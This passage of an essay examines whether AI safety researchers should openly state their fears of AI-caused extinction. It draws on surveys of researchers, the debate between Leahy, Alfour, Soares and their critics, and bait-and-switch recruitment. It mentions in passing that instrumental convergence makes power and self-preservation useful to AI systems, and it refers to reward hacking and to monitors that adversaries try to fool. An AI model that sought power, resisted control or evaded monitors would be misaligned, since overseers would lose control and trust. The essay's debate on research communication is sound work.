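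All of these people are established, and most work at companies whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they were not contradicting their employers. A doctoral student looking for a faculty job lacks that protection. Some caution remains even at the companies. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. The premise has therefore weakened a great deal for well-known researchers in industry, but it may hold for junior academics much as it did in 2022.

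### What researchers answer when someone asks

The best-known figures on researchers' beliefs come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

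Some researchers dislike the survey's extinction questions. Tim van Erven, an ML researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls the questions "baseless speculation" because they name no mechanism, and complains that the scenarios don't make clear what the hypothetical AI could do, or when. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the guesses are poor forecasts but still refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

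Grace also answers the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists did not push the median up, but 5% may simply be what people write when they have no view.

The newest large survey of AI authors with published details is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text answers by hand. They didn't ask for a probability because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at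 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4% named "alignment and control", which was counted separately, so a generous total for existential risk is about 7%. A further 5.1% were most worried about hype.

AI Impacts criticises this survey for its low response rate and for dropping a fifth of the completed forms. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited. They did not pay respondents, whereas Grace's team did and also sent many reminders. The two sets of answers are still compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is certain could sincerely name misinformation as their greatest worry.

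*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey that bears more directly on legitimacy. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and also approached about a hundred doctoral students and some fellows of a safety programme. Of the 111 who responded, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents thought that the risks are overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

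| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 authors from six venues, in 2023 | 4,260 authors of preprints, in 2024 | 111 people, two thirds of them academics |
| Share of those invited | 15% | About 4% | About 10% |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one thing that worries you most | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? |
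| Answer | Median 5% | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control | 77% agree |

Field also found that respondents who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Familiarity with it was negatively correlated (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, but accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. It was barely correlated (0.09) with the belief that researchers should be concerned.

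The correlation is weak, and worrying about AI may lead people to learn the vocabulary rather than the reverse. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who were far less likely to call the risks overstated, and they alone could account for part of the correlation.

None of these surveys measured what happens to a colleague who raises extinction. They do show that the subject was more familiar to ordinary ML authors than the word "toxic" suggests, though it was rarely their main concern. The surveys are also getting old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put Grace's question to 241 language models, still compares their answers with those researchers gave in 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers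 questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests a large shift in mood, but a researcher can want a slowdown because of jobs or the concentration of power, without thinking about extinction.

### Whom the respectable problems attract

Hendrycks argued in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 that ML safety needs thousands of researchers, ideally more than a third of the field. Most discussion of the subject then took place in the effective altruist community, which he thought was too small to supply them. Research that makes sense only if AGI is coming was, in his view, "a nonstarter" for most academics. He also thought the safety community would not grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people working on problems such as adversarial attacks, which matter both now and later. He therefore proposed setting aside "alignment philosophy arguments", offering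 interesting problems, and making work on safer systems prestigious.

The plan draws on Hendrycks's view that desirable properties in ML come from many small gains, which a few people "with the purest intentions" cannot produce alone. A larger community also lowers the cost of safety methods, which makes them easier to adopt. Neither benefit depends on what the researchers believe. If a student halves the cost of finding hidden functions in a network, the method works equally well whether or not the student worries about extinction. This part of the case for mainstream framing holds even if the legitimacy it earns never carries over to catastrophic risk, provided that the small gains are relevant to the failures that people fear.

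Some evidence suggests that the approach attracted people. As early as 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside saw safety becoming more normal through its association with robustness and reliability. Mechanistic interpretability later drew in academics who had no stake in the extinction debate, although wording was far from the only attraction. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed grant recipients. Hendrycks, now director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A respectable problem can evidently attract able people to work that Hendrycks, an advocate of the strategy, considers a mistake.

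Programmes that are open about their concern with AI risk now attract able people too. MATS explicitly trains alignment researchers and is funded largely by donors who care about the risks of transformative AI, yet Transformer describes it as nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Respectable problems still draw good researchers, but the argument also relied on anything tied to AGI drawing almost nobody, which is less true now.

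### Whether the standing carries over

Mainstream technical work could earn a researcher respect that helps their warnings get heard, or it could make a related topic respectable by association.

Individual researchers clearly can carry credibility from technical work over to warnings about extinction. Paul Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which deliberately left superintelligence aside. Ten years later, Christiano publicly warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported it as news because of who was speaking. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind scientist known for interpretability research, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers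 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

It is less clear that mainstream framing deserves the credit. Christiano had worked on alignment for years, and much of his standing came from technical results that would have impressed colleagues however they were described. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit the argument even less well. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their authority came from decades of neural network research unrelated to safety. A young researcher could reasonably conclude from their example that to be heard, one should do excellent ML of any kind and then speak plainly.

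Mainstream framings have a poor record of earning legitimacy for topics. Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, but more than eight years later, 58% of Field's respondents, and 63% of the academics among them, had never heard of it or knew only the name. The broader and less carefully framed "AI alignment problem" was better known, with 33% unfamiliar. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, worries about poor performance and robustness were a separate category from existential risk, and similarly few respondents held each. These figures do not suggest that respect for robustness as a topic had led to concern about existential risk.

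Other people can also use a respectable vocabulary for different purposes, as Raji and Dobbe did when they applied the list of problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) to present harms.

Hendrycks made a more modest claim in 2021, that a community that has not learned to deal with existing risks will be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. Nobody has tested this directly. It predicts that individual researchers will move from existing risks to unfamiliar ones over time, which can't be inferred from a topic's standing. The premise was never well supported as a claim about topics, and it still isn't. It looks stronger in 2026 than it did before as a claim about respected individuals, though for reasons that have little to do with framing.

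### What candour would have cost

In May 2023, nineteen months after Hendrycks had explained the choice to keep existential risk implicit, his own organisation released a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), twenty-eight countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them. The same paper cautions that greater concern does not necessarily change policy, and the order of events doesn't prove that the statement caused any of this. But as a way to gain standing, the statement took very little work, since it needed no benchmarks or research agenda.

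The extinction statement also came six months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers may have been able to speak candidly in 2023 only because AI had suddenly become impressive, in which case the same sentence would have won little support in 2016. The timing suggests that progress in AI contributed more to the change than framing did. "Concrete Problems" had been in circulation for six years when Hendrycks and Woodside called safety a toxic word, and about a year later the leaders of the field were signing a statement about extinction.

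Researchers became far more willing to discuss extinction risk publicly and sign statements about it, but their beliefs seem to have changed much less. According to AI Impacts, the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2016 and 2023, although the later survey covered more venues. They did come to expect faster progress. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey, by 2047. So neither seven years of mainstream framing nor the first year of ChatGPT visibly shifted the typical estimate of extinction risk.

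A defender of mainstream framing can reply that it helped build the community that was ready to use the opportunity created by progress in AI. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that new methods regularly make old techniques in ML obsolete, but that datasets and research communities survive. They wrote that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been many more professors to train students in 2022. This defense is plausible, and the surveys can't rule it out because they measure opinions, not how many trained people a field has available.

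Part of Field's survey comes closest to an experiment. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Two described dangers from advanced AI, one in Stuart Russell's measured style and the other as a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A third was Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern whichever passage people read, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant.

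Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It is equally weak evidence against the idea that candid arguments repel ML researchers and against Field's suggestion that explaining the concepts would persuade them. It did not test how making such arguments at work affects a researcher's reputation.

Open discussion of extinction also tends to gather people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at 40–60% beforehand. The median among AI researchers is 5%. An organiser could fill such an event with little effort and still gain no standing with the average NeurIPS author.

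Milder wording may still make it easier to unite a large group. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes its request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and The Decoder counts more than 1,200 signatures and notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The extinction statement had fewer signatures at its release, but the companies have grown and the fear has spread since 2023, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The premise that candour would have done more harm than good is still believable for someone without an established name in 2016. It is plainly false for Hinton in 2023 or Christiano in 2026, and there is very little evidence either way for a second-year doctoral student today.

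## What candour requires, and the argument for it

A doctoral student who is wondering whether to speak about extinction can do more than speak or keep quiet. Suppose the student studies reward hacking in traffic simulators, mainly out of fear that a far more capable system could one day have the same fault, and gives a conference talk about the work. Candour about that motive comes in degrees:

1. Stating a falsehood: someone asks whether the work has anything to do with extinction, and the student says no.
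2. Implying a falsehood: the student opens with accurate figures on commuting times, chosen so that the audience will take congestion for the motive.
3. Omitting the motive: the talk covers the theorem and the experiments but not why the student picked the problem.
4. Mentioning the motive without emphasis: the last slide notes that the same fault in advanced systems could threaten humanity.
5. Leading with it: the first slide gives the risk of extinction as the reason for the work.

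Only the first of these is a lie under the traditional philosophical definition. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a lie on this definition as a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. The commuting figures would be a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, which can deceive without being a lie. On the traditional view, a person can deceive by saying nothing but cannot lie that way. Some philosophers think allowing someone to keep a false belief deceives them, while others distinguish deceiving a person from merely keeping them "in the dark". A minority define lying broadly enough to include withholding information with intent to deceive.

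Whether an omission misleads therefore depends on what the audience assumes about the speaker's motives. If people at the conference assume that someone who studies traffic cares about traffic, the student's silence leaves them with a false belief, but if they assume nothing, as is probably common among people listening to a theorem, they are only uninformed. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentions its motive without emphasizing it, in an appendix that rates research problems by their effect on "permanent catastrophes".

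The two best-known arguments for candour go further than that. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, want people to state their beliefs about the danger publicly and unequivocally, at least as prominently as any milder position they promote. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants people who talk about AI danger to lead with whatever they think the main problem is.

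### Hiding a belief as a form of lying

Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* after talking about a halt to AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They kept hearing that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but is infeasible, and that anyone who asks for something infeasible loses credibility on what is feasible. On this reasoning, it is sensible to ask for what is achievable and be tactful about the rest, without saying anything false. People who reason this way are trying to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions that listeners treat as respectable.

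Leahy and Alfour argue first that concealing one's beliefs about extinction risk is lying. They count hiding a belief as lying when it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the intention. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to adopt stronger safety measures as its models become more capable. Many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly, but said only in private that a saner world would already have stopped AI development. According to Leahy and Alfour, politicians and journalists concluded that the safety community thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

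Leahy and Alfour also argue that hiding a belief is wrong, and call it "lying for personal gain" because the person who does it gets influence in return. One commenter found this silly, since most people don't describe influence sought for everyone's benefit as personal gain. Leahy and Alfour think people should be honest even if they expect honesty to increase the chance of disaster. They have practical reasons too, including that tactical silence has more side effects than people expect and that junior staff copy their leaders. They accept that people who speak up will suffer for it in the short term.

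Their last argument is about coordination. Suppose a hundred researchers privately think that AGI development should stop, and each would say so once ten others had. If nobody starts, all hundred stay silent, and each sees a field in which nobody seems to agree. If ten spoke first, the other ninety would follow. Leahy and Alfour don't use numbers, but this is roughly what they mean when they tell readers who feel stuck in the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". They imagine Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the funder Open Philanthropy issuing a joint press release in favour of a stop, then safety staff at the AI companies repeating it, then those companies' leaders.

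The coordination argument doesn't depend on calling silence lying, because a group can fail to discover that it agrees even if every member's silence is innocent. There is also some testimony that people in AI policy discourage each other from speaking. A commenter who had interviewed policy specialists while evaluating a grant reported that almost all of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well", meaning that an amateur's blunder in one meeting could discredit a similar proposal months later. The commenter thought this worry was justified but guessed that it also pushed everyone towards saying the same safe things.

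Alfour defended the broad definition in *On lies and liars*, which defines lying as communicating "anti-information" that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission and misdirection, even by accident. Alfour allows exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding or to strangers who pry into one's private life, but wants extremely high standards when the subject is extinction. A reader of *On lies and liars* objected that nobody with finite time could consistently avoid lies of omission. Another commenter, discussing the original post, gave the example of not mentioning that one takes iron supplements once a week, which leaves nearly everyone with a false belief but bothers nobody.

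What candour requires seems to depend on whether listeners would expect to be told something if it were true. Nobody expects to hear about iron supplements, but a politician who asks a safety expert for advice probably expects to be told if the expert thinks everyone may die. The audience at a conference talk about traffic control is somewhere in between.

A very narrow definition of candour, which only rules out false statements, would allow the student to open with commuting times. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* argues that people who have strong incentives to deceive, and whose only rule is to avoid false statements, train themselves to mislead in other ways, such as false implications, selective reporting and the motte-and-bailey.

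### What the critics replied

The reply with the most votes on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Leahy and Alfour of winning the argument through their definition of lying. The commenter said that most people would call hiding one's beliefs misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that calling it a "lie" makes the other side defend something that sounds indefensible. The commenter also argued that promoting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, so long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere.

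The wage example also fits research. A researcher who fears extinction can work on robustness because it is tractable, publishable and somewhat relevant, without deceiving anyone. But the condition still applies, and the researcher would be lying if a colleague asked whether robustness worries them most and they said yes.

Other critics said that Leahy and Alfour had misjudged what the people they accused believed. One commenter, who was friendly with several of the groups under attack, thought that many of their members expected policies other than a pause to bring the risk below 10%. The commenter personally thought that well-implemented scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5%, partly by stopping development where necessary. Christiano, whom the post singled out for "the loudest silence", answered that he had often said building AI later and more slowly would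 lower the risk, but that this looked costly and politically difficult. If only eight researchers in the example want a stop, their eight honest statements will have no further effect. Leahy and Alfour's claim that "many" agree with them rests on private conversations that readers can't check.

Their claim is harder to assess because its wording is ambiguous. They write that AGI progress should already have stopped and that if it doesn't, "there's more than a 10% chance we all die". As another commenter pointed out, this could refer to stopping today or at some point before it is too late, and far more people would accept the second.

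In a further reply, one commenter distinguished acknowledging the danger from endorsing a remedy. They would press a magic button that halted AGI progress for fifty years, but didn't think a generic pause would make good government policy. They compared this with climate change, where scientists helped by saying the danger was real, but pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt the cause. By this standard, the heads of the AI companies had already been candid about the danger when they signed the extinction statement five months earlier. Leahy and Alfour want people to say which policy they would prefer in an ideal world, which is much more than candid messaging about one's motive requires.

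Some defenders of reticence add that people would tell the truth if asked directly. Commenters tested this claim against a Senate hearing where a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, what risk AGI posed. Matheny said "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and recommended measures such as outside audits. One commenter believed that Matheny was more worried than this suggested. Another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The exchange can't settle much, because someone sincerely unsure would have given the same answer.

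OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, took a position between the two sides. She agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but found the language of lying and cowardice "off". She once held much the same view as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. Her view may have changed because she learned what works there, or because she joined the group whose habits she used to criticise.

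### Soares's case for courage

Soares is more concerned with whether reticence works than with whether it is wrong. In June 2025, while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, he published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues first that listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment because people are good at reading social cues. An audience learns to treat extinction as shameful if the speaker does, and can more easily take it seriously when the speaker mentions it as an obvious, serious threat. Grace (2021) had described a related bias, a social pull towards nonchalance regardless of the stakes, and suggested that people correct for it in themselves.

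The second claim is that evasive arguments sound false. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a person's reasons for considering deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism secondary leave gaps in any argument that treats these as the main problem. Listeners notice the gaps and conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. The page adds that remedies for deepfakes do little about superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people step by step from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. This contradicts Sharkey's plan, which relied on that gradual approach.

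Soares stated the third claim most clearly in the discussion that followed the post. People imagine saying something far from the social consensus, feel uncomfortable, and take the discomfort as evidence that the audience would react badly. They then avoid the subject, or raise it so apologetically that it goes badly. Either way, they don't find out how a plain statement would have gone.

Courage here is about what the speaker says and doesn't require rudeness. A footnote to *A case for courage* says that a speaker can be courageous while telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree and offering to work together on other things. Soares's test is whether the speaker has named the main problem, and how bad they think it is, in plain language. "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes if the speaker believes it. Someone who fears superintelligence but tells an audience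 only that terrorists shouldn't get help with bioweapons fails, even though the statement is true.

### The book and the bill

Soares's main evidence is how people reacted to the book, which has a very blunt title. Soares recalls asking seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Distant acquaintances of acquaintances also responded well, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Famous people, however, rarely answered unsolicited emails. Some elected officials praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote the post, no member of Congress who had done so would endorse it publicly. The authors had tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

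The endorsements show that a writer can state the extinction risk bluntly and still hold the attention of serious people. They don't show that the same people would have been less receptive to a milder book, since nobody offered them one. The most informative endorsement may be the qualified one from John Shanahan, a retired general who had led the US Defense Department's AI centre. He was sceptical that AI would lead to human extinction but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

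Soares also describes a dinner where people who worried about AI could only bring themselves to say that it might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was more worried that self-improving AI could wipe everyone out, and that this could begin within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged him. One dinner can't show how often that happens, and someone arguing for candour is more likely to remember the stories that support it.

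SB 1047 is a more contested case. In Soares's summary, this California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have survived. Soares concluded the opposite, because national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as a burden on a promising industry and seemed not to have heard anything about extinction. Soares wrote that a bill asking for annual reports would look "fishy" if its drafters really thought that everyone might die.

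Soares concedes that this history fits both explanations. A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a more explicit bill to have less chance of passing but to do more good to the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. The story is therefore weak evidence that candour persuades legislators, but better evidence that people who agree about the danger can want different things from a message, in this case a law or a change in what politicians talk about.

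Timing also complicates the argument. The commenter who asked about the bill thought attitudes in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares thought this explained only part of the change, because officials had been surprisingly receptive since the summer of 2023 and blunt advocates had spent years making the argument to them. Another commenter, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance to printing "extinction" or even "AGI", which they thought had since disappeared. The drafter of SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what was respectable, but added that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023.

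### An audience that can check the argument

Most of this evidence comes from officials, retired generals and public figures. Soares gives only one sentence on how the group closest to ML researchers responded: "Most people who work in AI declined to comment." Many of them may have been busy, or worried about their employers, so this doesn't show they disliked the book. But the best results came from people who, unlike ML researchers, have no professional stake in the subject.

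ML researchers can also contest the premises. Soares suggests answering dismissive listeners by pointing out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers are worried, and asking what the listener knows that they don't. An official has little to say to that, but a researcher can name equally eminent colleagues who disagree. One commenter on the post called the appeal to authority cherry-picking, and another replied that it was a fair way to show that the concern isn't absurd. It can do little more than that with an ML audience, who will next want to know why a system that exploits a badly written reward should be expected to seek power over people, a question that confident delivery doesn't answer.

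Another commenter in the same discussion agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but warned against treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and don't feel free to disagree. This commenter tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take people's belongings. Soares agreed that speakers should pay attention to what their listeners already believe. The warning matters a great deal with ML researchers. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so a speaker who mentions it as though everyone accepts it will lose most of that audience.

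The claim that evasion sounds false applies to some technical framings more than others. Evasion sounds false when the stated reason doesn't match the work, as when someone who wants to stop the race to superintelligence talks about deepfakes. The mainstream case for studying reward hacking has no such mismatch, because a faulty traffic controller is already a good reason to study it, so a colleague has no cause for suspicion. The mismatch is larger when the mainstream problem is only loosely connected to catastrophe. If a researcher justifies work on anomaly detection by the needs of factory operators, then spends most of the paper on monitors that an intelligent adversary is trying to fool, an expert will notice that something is missing, probably sooner than an official would.

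Leahy and Alfour's coordination argument may apply to ML researchers better than anything in Soares's argument. A 2022 essay argued that ML researchers know so little about the arguments for AGI risk because those arguments spread slowly. Researchers who change their minds usually don't tell their colleagues, because AGI sounds weird, colleagues might hear an attack on the field, and scientists have few precedents for steering research by its distant consequences. The essay recommended being "way too blunt and candid". It claimed that Stephen Hawking's careful warning in 2014 had done little, whereas Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" got people talking. That is a single episode with many possible causes. A much better test would be to survey ML researchers on both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe, since a large gap would mean that they agree more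 than they realise and that candour could reveal it.

The candid argument can also sound like an accusation to ML researchers in a way that it doesn't to officials. One commenter on Soares's post called for stigmatising everyone who works in the AGI industry, and the thread went on to discuss whether such people were comparable to Nazi functionaries. A participant who worked on alignment at OpenAI was willing to talk with people who held different opinions but would not accept that comparison. Soares had asked for none of this. But a researcher who tells colleagues, however politely, that their field may kill everyone should expect some of them to hear a judgement on their jobs.

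### Candour is separate from confidence

Leahy and Alfour write of a chance above 10%, and the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book contains no probability. Candour means matching what one says to what one believes, so a candid person need not sound certain. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% is candid in saying 5%. If the same researcher announced that everyone is going to die, however brave that sounded, it would be a false statement, the first and worst item on the list of degrees.

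One commenter, who disagreed with Soares on many things and didn't believe the claim in the book's title, strongly agreed that people should share their concerns without shame. The commenter added that people can be just as direct about a milder belief, such as that there is a real route to existential catastrophe and society should do more about it. Soares's own examples mostly support this, since whether they show cowardice depends on what the speaker believes. Opening with "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" is cowardly for someone who thinks the danger is substantial, but accurate for someone who thinks the chance is very small.

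Soares does object to vague phrases like "extreme risks". He complained that they let a speaker pretend that the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday, and compared using them to discussing "gravity risks" in a car speeding towards a cliff. Even a rough number prevents this. A speaker who says "I'd guess about 5%, and I wouldn't defend the exact figure" is being humble, but would find it quite hard to back away from the estimate later.

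Another commenter warned that talk of small chances and enormous consequences reminds people of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising a huge reward at very long odds, and that people hear such claims so often that they learn to ignore them. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is small. A third commenter disagreed, having met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or lower. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how listeners react to 5%, the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers.

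People can also be candid while unsure about remedies. Soares thought that people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% forget that they agree the situation is reckless, and then sound hesitant when an official asks. A commenter whose estimate was nearer 25% replied that, at that level of risk, a badly managed stop could make things much worse, so they couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without describing the kind of stop they meant. They compared this with Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but didn't control what replaced it. Someone else observed that people with such doubts often don't say that they wish the race weren't happening, and the commenter agreed to say so more consistently.

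We still can't infer a researcher's motive from the probability they assign to extinction. Two students could both put the risk at 5%, but one studies reward hacking because of that risk, while the other likes the mathematics and hardly thinks about extinction. The second student can give the traffic talk as the audience expects it, opening with commuting times, without hiding anything.

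## When a framing becomes a bait-and-switch

A researcher who opens a talk with commuting times to hide a fear of extinction misleads the audience, but that alone is not a bait-and-switch. The term comes from retail. A shop advertises a cheap television, and customers who travel there for it hear that it has sold out and that a dearer model is in stock. Carried over to research, the charge has four conditions:

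1. Someone advertises one thing, such as a chance to work on robustness.
2. They intend to move the audience to something else, such as a career in preventing extinction.
3. The audience would want to know this before deciding.
4. The audience finds out only after committing time or reputation.

The second condition concerns the plan for the audience, which is different from the motive. A funder may pay for robustness research out of fear of extinction and want only that research from the researchers. The researchers then get what the advertisement promised, whether or not they care about the funder's motive. But if the funder sees a year of robustness work as preparation for a different job, there is a switch.

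The third condition is the hardest to check because it depends on what people would have done had they known. But a speaker who leaves something out for fear of putting the audience off expects the audience to care, and so can't easily claim afterwards that nobody would have minded. That expectation may still be wrong, or people may dislike a strange word more than the fact behind it.

### Practices that look similar

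When Sharkey proposed in 2017 that people say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", a commenter warned that this would end in a motte-and-bailey, with the broad idea of preventing accidents as the motte and "the specific long-term AGI scheme outlined by Bostrom and MIRI" as the bailey. People would get fewer funny looks, the commenter wrote, "but only by conflating and muddling the issues". Another comment in the thread suggests how this could happen with ML researchers, who already worry about narrow accidents such as car crashes. They could approve of preventing "AI accidents" with only those in mind, and an advocate could then count their approval as support for work on superintelligence.

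A motte-and-bailey is a move in an argument and doesn't require anyone to sign up for anything. A bait-and-switch happens to a person over time and doesn't require an argument, so an organiser could run one without ever defending a claim about AI. One can detect a motte-and-bailey by watching what an advocate says when a colleague objects to the extinction argument, but detecting a bait-and-switch requires asking what the recruits knew when they joined.

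Ordinary teaching also starts with the easy part. A physics course that begins with frictionless surfaces doesn't deceive its students, because they know harder material follows and enrolled to learn it. Sharkey hoped that newcomers would move from car crashes to superintelligence in small steps, which is teaching if they can see from the start where the steps lead.

Translating ideas into the listener's vocabulary is a separate case. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, once wrote a paper mainly to make alignment ideas understandable to ML researchers. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) calls the wider push to do this "a significant mistake" because it wasted time and confused the people doing the translating. Ngo doesn't suggest that it tricked the readers.

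Finally, someone may sincerely believe that present and future problems both matter. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, published an interview with Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", two months after the paper came out. Amodei traced his interest in safety to speech recognisers that worked well until someone spoke with an accent, and to a Google photo classifier that labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but thought that researchers should "for now" stick to the kinds of systems that already existed. Amodei risked little by mentioning Bostrom to a friendly host, the Future of Life Institute, but his account is still believable. Someone with both concerns can present either one without planning a switch, provided they are content for the audience to stay with the one presented.

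### Four invitations to one workshop

Suppose that an invented charity, the Larkfield Foundation, exists because its donors fear extinction from AI. It pays for a two-day workshop on robustness to distributional shift. It wants good papers from the workshop, but it has also planned a session for the first evening at which its staff will explain the danger from advanced AI and offer fellowships to people willing to work on it. An ML researcher might receive any of four invitations:

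- Silent: the email gives the topic and dates and offers to pay for travel.
- Funder named: it adds that the Larkfield Foundation is paying.
- Motive on the website: it also links to the foundation's site, which explains that Larkfield works to prevent human extinction.
- Motive in the first paragraph: it opens with "Larkfield is paying for this workshop because it believes advanced AI could cause human extinction."

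The silent invitation meets the first, second and fourth conditions. Larkfield advertises robustness but intends to recruit for something else. The guests find out on the first evening, after they have flown in and their names have appeared on the programme. The third condition depends on the guests, but many would surely want to know.

Naming the funder helps only if people recognise the name. When a chipmaker sponsors a workshop, people can guess why. Few ML researchers outside the safety community would learn anything from the name "Larkfield", although a careful one could now look it up.

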